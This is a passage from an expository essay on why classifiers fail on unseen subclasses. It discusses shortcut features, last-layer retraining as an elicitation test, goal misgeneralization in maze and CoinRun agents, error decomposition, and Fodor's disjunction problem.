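The classifier is the same in both cases, so evidence that a model uses a shortcut is not by itself evidence that it will fail on a given subclass, and good results on one new subclass don't show that it learned the intended rule. If the core feature is always right and the shortcut usually is, the classifier gives the shortcut some weight but always gives the core feature more, so it uses the shortcut without making errors. This simplified setup is far too simple to show how often any of this happens in real networks, but it does show that "it learned a shortcut" doesn't imply "it will fail", and that "it will fail" doesn't imply "it learned a shortcut".

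### Nobody has told the model which feature is core

Yang and colleagues take x_core as given. The more recent *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) does the same, stipulating one attribute that always matches the label and letting the others vary. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but in the Dalmatian case the dispute is over whether the model should have classified by body or by coat.

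Suppose a grooming salon wants to sort animals by coat and uses the same photographs, with curly and wiry dogs in one group and smooth-haired cats in the other. Its training set is identical to the dog classifier's except for the names of the labels, which an ordinary classifier treats as arbitrary codes. For the salon, coat is the core feature, body shape is the attribute, and the Dalmatian belongs with the cats. The designers' intention, rather than anything in the pictures or their labels, determines which answer is right. The formula reflects that intention only because someone has already chosen what to use as x_core.

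Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be important for these classification tasks, although one might expect shape to be the core feature for animals and texture to be a shortcut. They trained networks on repainted pictures in which texture was no longer a useful cue. For one network on Living-17, accuracy on unseen subclasses fell from 58% to 44%. Some of the loss must come from the odd look of the training pictures, since accuracy on seen subclasses also fell, from 92% to 79%. But the network also kept a smaller share of its accuracy when the subclasses changed than it did when trained on ordinary pictures.

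### How BREEDS settles the intended label

Santurkar and colleagues needed broad labels that could defensibly be applied to unseen subclasses. WordNet already groups ImageNet's classes by meaning, but the members of a group often look little alike. Umbrellas and roofs, for example, are both "coverings". They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, grouping classes by appearance and putting equally specific labels on the same level. They then drew the same number of subclasses for each label and split them between training and testing. In Living-17, the "dog" images show bloodhounds and Pekinese in training, and Great Pyrenees and papillons in testing. Both sets come from the same photograph collection, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from a change in how the pictures were gathered. Accuracy still depends on the choice of split, and it falls further when the test subclasses are more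 distantly related to the training ones.

Some of the resulting labels are still odd. In Entity-30, the training examples of "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the unseen ones include corn and acorns. Cucumbers and squash count as vegetables. These labels fit neither the culinary definition of fruit, which excludes corn, nor the botanical one, which includes cucumbers. The unseen examples of "footwear" include knee pads and Christmas stockings. A network that gets these wrong has departed from the benchmark's rule, but it's hard to see how it could have learned that rule from the training pictures.

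The human study checked whether the labels were reasonable overall. For each pair of unnamed groups, annotators saw 20 training pictures per group and sorted 12 new ones. On Entity-30 and Living-17, the small drop in accuracy for unseen subclasses was within the margin of error. Annotators did worse on groups taken from WordNet without hand editing.

The study shows that the examples and people's prior expectations together usually determine the label, but not that the examples alone do. Although the researchers left out the group names so that annotators would rely only on the pictures, a person who sees twenty bloodhounds and Pekinese will still think "dogs", and has probably seen a Great Pyrenees before. The forced choice also helped, since corn is easy to group with fruit if the only other option is shoes.

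The WordNet comparison also suggests this. People had example pictures there too, but the groups matched their expectations less well, and their accuracy was lower. The evidence is not decisive, because they also did worse on new pictures of subclasses they had already seen, so some of those groups may have been too varied to learn from a few pictures. The networks in the main BREEDS experiments had far more labeled pictures than the annotators, but they started from random weights. They had no earlier experience of animals, fruit or shoes from which to infer which of the rules that fit the examples a person would have in mind.

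## Could the model have labelled the subclass correctly?

A network that labels a Dalmatian "cat" may still have computed everything it needed to label it "dog". If so, a small adjustment should be enough to get the right answer, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues mean by being capable of a task. An elicitation test makes such an adjustment and checks whether the answers improve.

### Three elicitation tests

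Suppose a network has learned to sort animals by coat and gets Dalmatians wrong. A researcher can remove this shortcut by repainting each Dalmatian as a plain gray shape, then test the network on the new pictures. If it now answers "dog", it can recognize a dog's body, and the coat had been outweighing that evidence. The test can't teach the network anything, because no weights change. But the researcher has to know what the shortcut is and be able to remove it without spoiling the rest of the picture.

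Another test, called a linear probe, uses the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes from a picture. The researcher runs pictures of varied dogs and cats through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict from them whether the body is a dog's or a cat's. A linear classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little to work out body shape by itself. If it classifies new pictures accurately, that layer probably encodes body shape already. The pictures must include smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired cats, since otherwise the classifier could succeed by using the coat.

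The remaining test is to retrain only the last layer. The researcher keeps all earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which coat and label are no longer correlated. This is the same calculation as training a linear probe on the second-to-last layer to predict the label. A probe on an earlier layer can succeed where this test fails, because later layers may have discarded the information.

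### Birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied these tests to networks that relied heavily on shortcuts. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, each image shows a bird from one photograph pasted onto a land or water scene from another, and the network must classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Kirichenko et al. also made a version with no mismatches, so that waterbirds on land and landbirds on water became unseen subclasses.

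They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. The network trained without mismatches scored 38.4%, which is worse than chance. When they showed it the same birds on plain gray, it scored 94%. It could therefore recognize the birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against gray, which scored 95.5% on those pictures.

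The reverse task gave a similar result. When the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The failure therefore doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier to learn than birds.

The 94% may overstate what the network could do with the background present, because removing a background also removes clutter. The network trained only on gray had no chance to learn that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 75.2%. Retraining the last layer avoids this problem because it leaves the pictures alone. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained without mismatches and retrained the last layer on balanced sets, with 56 pictures of each combination. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. (The starting figure differs from 38.4%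 because the training settings were different.)

They also found why so small a change was enough on Waterbirds. The network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. It computed the two scores almost independently and added them at the end, much like the flight assistant that had the right features but the wrong weights.

One of these experiments comes close to the comparison with learning from scratch that Shah and colleagues' standard requires. On a balanced set of a few hundred pictures, retraining the last layer of a network trained on standard Waterbirds gave 93.1% worst-group accuracy, while training every layer from scratch on the same set gave 35.6%.

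### Where the ability came from

All the successful Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this pretraining mattered, both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to classify whether a person is blond, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. The figures below are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining, and both training sets included their usual exceptions to the shortcut.

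| How the earlier layers were trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| On ImageNet, then on the collection | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| On ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| On the collection only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the ability came from pretraining on ImageNet. A network trained only on Waterbirds scored near the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the dataset is so small. On CelebA, training on the dataset taught the network to recognize hair color, even though gender was available as a shortcut.

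The diagnosis doesn't depend on where an ability came from. The pretrained Waterbirds network could distinguish the birds and the one without pretraining largely couldn't, so the second network's failure is a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition. The same pictures, labels and shortcut can therefore lead to either kind of failure, depending on what the network learned beforehand. But the Waterbirds result is poor evidence that a network will learn the core feature from examples that a shortcut explains equally well.

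Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. Group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, group DRO reached 90% and ordinary training 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly given the features better weights, and the features themselves were no better. The choice of architecture and pretraining affected the quality of the features much more than the training method did.

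### Two pictures in one

The Dominoes experiments are a better test of what a network learns from ambiguous labels, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST digit collection, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify. The correct label depends on the bottom half, which shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The third version is called MNIST-CIFAR because its vehicles come from the CIFAR collection of small photographs.

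When the top digit matched the label on every training picture, the network relied on it completely, and its worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A linear classifier trained on the network's final features, using pictures in which the halves varied independently, identified the bottom half with about 99% worst-group accuracy for the digits. It also did well for the clothing but could not reliably tell cars from trucks.

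The clothing result doesn't show that the network learned anything about clothes from the ambiguous labels, even though it looks like an unused ability. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, which taught them nothing about the bottom halves, and then retrained the last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks that had seen both halves in training did clearly better on the digits, but about the same on clothing and vehicles. So a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 already has features that can separate coats from dresses.

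When the top digit matched the label in 99% of training pictures instead of all of them, a linear classifier could recover the bottom half in all three versions, including the one with vehicles. It was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone, and more accurate than the control. The 1% of counterexamples was enough for the network to learn the core feature, but not always enough for it to use that feature consistently.

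Another experiment, with colored digits, had no such sharp divide. The network learned to sort digits into five groups, each with its own color in training. When every digit had its group's color, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. When 5% of the digits had the wrong color, retraining raised it from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% that a network reached when color and label were unrelated.

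Dominoes also exposed a weakness in removing the shortcut. The test blacked out the top half of each image to see whether the network would then use the bottom half. But a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black square may look more like a 1 to the network, which could still be using the top half to classify the image.

### Measuring how much comes back

Elicitation results are easier to compare as a share of the gap between the original network's accuracy and that of a network fully trained on the subclass. In an invented example, a network gets 40% of an unseen subclass right, 85% after last-layer retraining, and a fully trained network gets 90%. The gap is 90 − 40 = 50 points, and retraining recovers 85 − 40 = 45 of them, or 45/50 = 90%, which suggests the network already had nearly all of the ability before retraining.

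Suppose someone takes a network of the same design with random weights, trains only its last layer on the same pictures, and gets 60%. By the same calculation, this network recovers (60 − 40)/50 = 40% of the gap, even though it had no existing ability to bring out. Its random features contained some usable information, and the last layer learned the rest from the pictures. A fairer comparison starts from 60%, where the trained network's features add 25 of a possible 30 points, or about 83%. The conclusion still holds here, but if the untrained network had reached 84%, the trained features would have added only 1 of a possible 6 points, and the same 90% would be very little evidence of an existing ability.

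Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of large letters built out of small copies of another letter. Even when the image network was untrained, a linear classifier applied to one of its layers could identify either the large letter or the small one with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing among the 23 possibilities.

### The mixed verdict on new breeds

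Santurkar and colleagues retrained the last layer of their BREEDS networks on pictures of the unseen subclasses. This table gives the results for ResNet-50. The last column shows accuracy on seen subclasses, as a stand-in for the accuracy that full training on the unseen ones would give. The two groups should be about equally hard because the researchers split the subclasses at random.

| Task | Seen subclasses | Unseen, before | Unseen, after retraining | Share of gap recovered |
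|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |

Retraining the last layer helped a great deal on every task, but none of the networks matched one trained from start to finish on the unseen subclasses. So both explanations seem partly right. Many of the errors came from the last layer's weights, since new weights on the same features corrected them. The rest probably came from features the network lacked. An average over dozens of subclasses may also hide large differences, with some breeds fully recovered and others hardly at all.

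Another of their experiments suggests that the problem is in the last layer. Networks did worse on unseen subclasses that were only distantly related to the seen ones, but accuracy after retraining was about the same for every split. New weights could therefore correct the additional errors on the distantly related subclasses.

However, there are good reasons not to treat the shares as measures of hidden ability. Santurkar and colleagues retrained on all the training pictures of the unseen subclasses for 40,000 steps of 128 pictures each, or about 5.1 million presentations, compared with a few hundred pictures on Waterbirds. They also chose the best of 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test pictures, and they report no result for an untrained network. Retraining almost any network this way might have produced some of the recovered accuracy.

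Kirichenko and colleagues got a much smaller recovery when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On pictures in which the two conflict, such as an object of one kind with the surface of another, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on repainted pictures, in which texture was no longer informative, raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on the repainted pictures gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer therefore recovered 12.6 of the 60 percentage points, or 21%. The last layer can give shape somewhat more weight, but most of the change required different features.

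### When retraining teaches

Retraining the last layer may teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. Suppose the network can't recognize a dog's body but has a feature that responds to black spots on white. If the retraining pictures include Dalmatians labeled "dog", the new last layer can learn that spots mean "dog" and do well on new Dalmatians without recognizing any part of a dog. The Waterbirds test largely prevents this because each background appears equally often with both labels, so background doesn't help predict the label. The BREEDS test doesn't prevent it, so a new last layer could learn from pictures of Great Pyrenees to label thick white fur "dog". A stricter test would retrain on some unseen breeds and measure accuracy on others.

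The choice of retraining pictures explains most of the gain even on the standard collections. Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the retraining data appeared to have the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that retraining gave a large improvement when the new data had a better balance of groups than the original data, and none when the balance really was the same. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that retraining on pictures the network had not trained on would give a less biased last layer.

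This result makes sense if the test works by showing the network which rule the designers intended. The network can learn that from exceptions to the shortcut, but not from more pictures of ordinary cases. A researcher who retrains on data with the old imbalance may therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the network lacks the ability.

A disappointing result may also reflect a poorly fitted last layer. On Waterbirds, the last layer received 2,048 features per picture but had only about 500 pictures to learn from, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a gain from whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.

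Shah and colleagues set no threshold for how much tuning counts as "a little". A few hundred pictures is clearly different from five million presentations, but nobody has a principled way to draw a line between them. Language models raise the same problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making an already accessible behavior more likely from expanding what the model can do, and points out that training on good demonstrations may do either.

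Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy and the number of examples needed don't cleanly separate the two, and propose measuring the information that a model absorbs from its tuning data. The model predicts each label before training on it, and its loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given that prediction. A 50–50 guess costs 1 bit. The excess description length adds up how much worse each of these predictions is than the finished model's average on new examples:

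EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − average test loss of the final model)

In another invented example, two networks both start by guessing and end at 0.1 bits per picture. One guesses for 20 pictures and then suddenly drops to 0.1, so it absorbs about 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The other takes 400 pictures and absorbs about 360 bits. Both have the same accuracy before and after, but the first result looks much more like bringing out an existing ability. The measure quantifies "a little tuning", but someone still has to decide how many bits are too many.

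### When the shortcut prevents learning

Underspecification may have contributed to an error even if a failed elicitation test shows that the failure was one of capability. The network may lack the ability to label the subclass correctly because a shortcut was available in training.

Hermann and Lampinen demonstrated this with pictures of simple shapes in various colors and textures. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, a linear classifier could read color from the trained network almost without error, but it did considerably worse on shape. In two of the network's layers, shape was even harder to read than before training, so the network had lost information about a feature that was enough to label every picture. Networks consistently favored color over shape and shape over texture. Color was also the easiest for a linear classifier to read from an untrained network,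 followed by shape and then texture.

A network can prefer a shortcut to a more reliable feature. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but no single linear layer could extract it. The network preferred the easy feature, which a linear layer could extract, even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. When the network wasn't using the hard feature, the researchers could not reliably recover it from the final hidden layer, and a nonlinear decoder hardly helped.

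These results seem to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks usually do learn the core feature. Part of the answer is noise, as Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, showed with a simple two-layer linear network. In their model, the core feature predicts the label with some random error of variance η_core², and the shortcut reflects the label with a random error of variance η_spu². The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature this share of the weight:

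α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

If the core noise has variance 1 and the shortcut noise has variance 4, the core feature gets 4/5 of the weight. After long training, retraining the last layer gives an error at most 1.25 times the best possible. If the variances are swapped, the core feature gets only 1/5 of the weight. The learned features mix the two, so a new last layer that amplifies the weak core signal also amplifies noise from the shortcut. In Waterbirds the core feature has no noise and the shortcut has 5%, so it is the favorable case. When Ye and colleagues added more noise to the core feature than to the shortcut in Dominoes pictures, training left a pretrained network with worse features for the task than it started with.

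For unseen subclasses, this formula often gives the core feature a small share. If the shortcut never failed in training, η_spu is 0, and any noise in the core feature reduces its share to 0. If neither feature has any noise, the formula is undefined (0/0), because every mixture of the two fits the training data perfectly.

Training time also affects whether a model can label the subclass correctly. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was a function of one set of positions and always gave the right label, while the shortcut was a simpler function of other positions and usually agreed with it. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with it more often. Even when the two agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but only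 with an endless supply of new examples. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final results. An elicitation test on a network that stopped training early could therefore miss an ability that further training would have produced.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the core feature and the shortcut, and that retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons. The test succeeds if a group of neurons has already learned the core feature, but retraining the last layer can't create that group.

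When a network fails the test, a researcher can train a new network with the same design on data that break the shortcut. If the new network learns the core feature, the design was adequate, and the original network probably lacked the ability because of its training examples. If the new network doesn't learn the feature, the design may be unable to compute it at all, as may be true of the one-layer Transformers that counted brackets instead of checking their nesting. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, both cases are capability failures, because the original network lacked the ability when it made its mistakes. In the first case, though, it lacked the ability only because a rival rule fitted the training data so well.

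## Do the errors follow another rule?

A successful elicitation test shows that a network could have labeled Dalmatians correctly, but not what rule, if any, it followed when it labeled them "cat". A coherence test checks whether one rival rule, stated in advance, predicts the network's answers on new cases.

The researcher starts with a rule that someone else could apply without seeing the model's answers, such as "a curly or wiry coat means dog and a smooth coat means cat". She then collects cases where this rule and the intended one disagree, runs the model on them, and counts how many of its answers match each rule. She excludes the errors that gave her the idea for the rule, because with enough effort anyone can find a rule that fits errors they have already seen.

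If the core feature and the shortcut feature have two values each, the possible cases form a grid:

| | Curly or wiry coat | Smooth coat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's body | Poodles, terriers: both rules give "dog" | Dalmatians, greyhounds: "dog" by body, "cat" by coat |
| Cat's body | Selkirk Rexes: "cat" by body, "dog" by coat | Ordinary cats: both rules give "cat" |

Training covered only the two cells where the rules agree. Either of the other two cells can distinguish the rules, but a good test uses both. Suppose the researcher tests ten greyhounds and ten Selkirk Rexes. A network that sorts by coat matches the coat rule on all 20. A network that answers "cat" whenever it can't identify the animal also labels every greyhound a cat, so the greyhounds alone can't distinguish the two networks. But it labels the Selkirk Rexes cats as well, so it matches the coat rule on only 10 of the 20. A network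 that answered at random would match the coat rule on 18 or more about once in 5,000 such tests.

For some pairs of rules, one combination of answers is impossible. Properly nested brackets always come in equal numbers, so no string can be nested and also have unequal numbers. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, every string on which the counting and nesting rules disagreed was therefore "true" by the counting rule. The 66 Transformers that always answered "true" on those strings may have been counting, or they may have answered "true" to anything unfamiliar, and we can't tell which from those strings alone.

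### Running past the coin

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the moved coin, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent generally still ran there when the researchers moved the coin.

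An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin and used this as the baseline for an agent that ignores coins. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, and "move right" describes their behavior only approximately. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomization reduced misses further.

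The agent might also have been heading for the end wall rather than following the rule "move right", since all the training levels ended in a wall. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits "move right" but not "move to the wall".

In the same test, the researchers also looked at the agent's critic, the part of its network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned a different rule from the actor, the part that chooses the moves, so a rule that predicts an agent's behavior may not describe everything the agent has learned.

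In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. This is the kind of mistake to expect from an agent that learned to collect keys rather than to open chests.

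### Which choice is an error?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding episodes in which the red line blocked the way). The agent was generalizing by color more than by shape.

It's much less clear that the agent made a mistake. In CoinRun, the designers' reward is still for reaching the coin, wherever it is, so an agent that runs past the coin loses reward. But the yellow line gives no indication of whether its color or its shape mattered. As with the grooming salon, which choice is an error depends on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers wanted yellow objects instead, the agent chose correctly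 89% of the time.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* repeated the experiment and found that shrinking the game's pictures for the agent made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%. Some of the agent's apparent preference for gems might therefore have come from not seeing the lines. The researchers redrew the objects and simplified the maze, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

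They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference, although they navigated the maze well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents switched to the line. Neither "go for the color" nor "go for the shape" predicts this switch.

A rule about color channels explains the errors better than "color" does. A computer image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel can detect a yellow gem and a green line, but not a red line against a black background. This leads to the new prediction that agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The channel rule doesn't explain every agent's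 behavior, since one preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

The researchers measured each agent's competence as well as its preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took about 96. An agent heading for one object also stepped on another, invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference. Without these two baselines, a clumsy agent could appear to have no preference, and accidental steps could make a consistent preference look inconsistent.

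### Coherent choices without a named rule

Brown and Young tested their maze agents for coherence without first proposing a rule. Each of the 108 agents learned to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. The 24 objects, which included a color and two shapes absent from training, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

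If an agent's choices are coherent in Brown and Young's sense, one score per object is enough to predict them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The agent should then choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

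This is good evidence that the choices weren't erratic, which training had done nothing to guarantee. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because the scores don't distinguish what the agent seeks from what it notices. An agent that detects crosses more easily than rings would reach crosses first, and a set of scores would fit its choices just as well.

Brown and Young found that shape usually raised the scores more than color did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. So a preference found in one kind of maze agent may not hold for another. Features of the first goal also kept their value after the second stage of training, even if the second goal lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the second goal's new feature gained less value. For instance, an agent trained on black crosses and then on red crosses would learn to value redness less than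 if its first goal had not been a cross.

The researchers also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. This comes closer to stating a rule in advance, because the model makes its prediction without observing the agent's behavior. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation. These results come from one network design and one type of maze, with one random seed per agent, and the color-channel results show how much the seed can affect an agent's preferences.

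### Regular errors that reflect inability

Errors can be systematic without coming from a rival rule. Suppose most of the training animals were cats, and the network answers "cat" whenever its features don't clearly favor any answer. An observer could predict that it will call every Dalmatian a cat, but it makes this error because it can't recognize Dalmatians.

A rival rule has to agree with the training labels, and "always say cat" doesn't, because it mislabels poodles. The rule "give familiar animals their usual label and call everything else a cat" does fit the training data, but it is defined by the network's familiarity with the picture rather than by any feature of the animal. It also predicts "cat" for a curly-haired cat, a badly blurred dog and perhaps a toaster, whereas the coat rule predicts "dog" for the curly-haired cat. The one-layer Transformers did fall back on a regular rule,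 judging unfamiliar strings by their first bracket.

The network may instead give each new animal the label of the familiar subclass it most resembles. A Dalmatian might then be labeled "cat" because it looks most like white short-haired cats. If the network's features mostly encode coat, this rule predicts nearly the same answers as the coat rule, and the choice between them may not matter much. If the features encode a mixture of coat, posture and background, editing the pictures can distinguish the two rules. Under the coat rule, giving a Dalmatian a curly coat and changing nothing else should change the answer to "dog", but the edited picture may still most resemble white short-haired cats.

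Passing the coherence test doesn't rule out inability either, as the sorter that can't detect body shape shows.

### Asking again and training again

Some models choose their answers partly at random, so a researcher can ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to divide a model's errors into a consistent part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

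Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance.

Suppose the labels are "dog", "cat" and "fox", the picture shows a dog, and each answer counts as 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. A model that always answers "cat" has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers "cat" half the time and "fox" half the time is also always wrong, but its answers are inconsistent. It has a squared bias of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.25. With only two labels, the error-incoherence for a single picture equals the share of correct answers, so it adds no information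 beyond accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from several 2025 language models, in tests that included science questions and programming tasks. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. So if a model still gets Dalmatians wrong after a vote among many of its answers, random slips don't explain the error.

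Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. That description may not fit subclass failures, because a model that can't distinguish a Dalmatian from a cat and always answers "cat" has high bias and no variance, yet it may not be pursuing any objective. They further divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from the intended one. The second part covers label error, but the first still includes both errors from following another rule and errors from a consistent inability.

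An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so its variance over repeated trials is zero even if its errors are haphazard from one Dalmatian to the next. Researchers can instead measure variance across different photographs of one dog, or across networks retrained with different seeds.

Retraining, by contrast, tests whether different runs produce the same preference. When agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly as many preferred one as the other. The agents look inconsistent as a group, although some individual agents had a strong preference. Differences between training runs are compatible with each run having learned a coherent rule. Retraining can also reveal rare results. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred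 a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

Comparing the errors of separately trained models can help. If two models each get 30% of new animals wrong and their errors are unrelated, both should get the same animal wrong about 9% of the time. A much larger overlap suggests a common cause. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger and more capable models become highly aligned. A shared rival rule would produce this alignment, but so would photographs in which the dog is hard to see. If the shared rule is the coat rule, the shared errors should be concentrated specifically on smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired cats.

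Confidence becomes more useful for the same reason. A network that sorts by coat should become less confident about wavy-haired animals, whether dogs or cats. If its confidence falls when the body is hard to see but the coat is clear, that is evidence against the coat rule.

### The frog and the pellet

No matter how many answers a rule predicts, other rules predict the same ones. Requiring the rule to be short excludes one that just lists every answer, but "curly coat" and "fine, irregular texture" are both short, and a finite set of errors may fit both.

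Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about a similar difficulty, which Jerry Fodor made famous as the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its habitat are mostly flies. If it snaps at a passing pellet, it may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing. Perhaps its internal signal means "fly or pellet", in which case the frog is right both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this problem threatens any theory on which a mental state means whatever causes it. On such a theory, whatever causes an apparent mistake is part of the meaning, so error is impossible.

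Fred Dretske's reply is the closest to the case of a trained classifier. He proposed that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that it responds to dogs and nothing else. If a fox triggers it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered it if one had turned up just before the lessons ended. The learner might therefore have learned "dog or fox", and the response to the fox is an error only because the teacher intended "dog". Likewise, a network that would have called a Dalmatian a cat on the last day of training might have learned a rule that counts Dalmatians as cats. Fodor considered the appeal to the teacher a defect because he wanted to explain meaning without presupposing anybody's thoughts. Developers aren't trying to do that, so they can say that "cat" is the wrong answer because they intended otherwise, but they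 can't tell from their own intention which rule the network learned.

Other replies appeal to evolution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out several. Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide, natural selection can't favor detecting one over the other. Kim Sterelny and Ruth Millikan answered that selection depends on causes. Evolution selected hearts for pumping blood, not for the thumping noise they make, because only the pumping helped animals survive. This works for hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties contributed to the frog's survival. The frog caught its prey by responding to small, dark, moving things, and benefited because they were food. The same problem arises in training a classifier, where the coat may have triggered the answer "dog", but the answer was correct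 because the animal was a dog.

The philosophers therefore disagree about which part of the story fixes the meaning, and their views give different verdicts on the Dalmatian:

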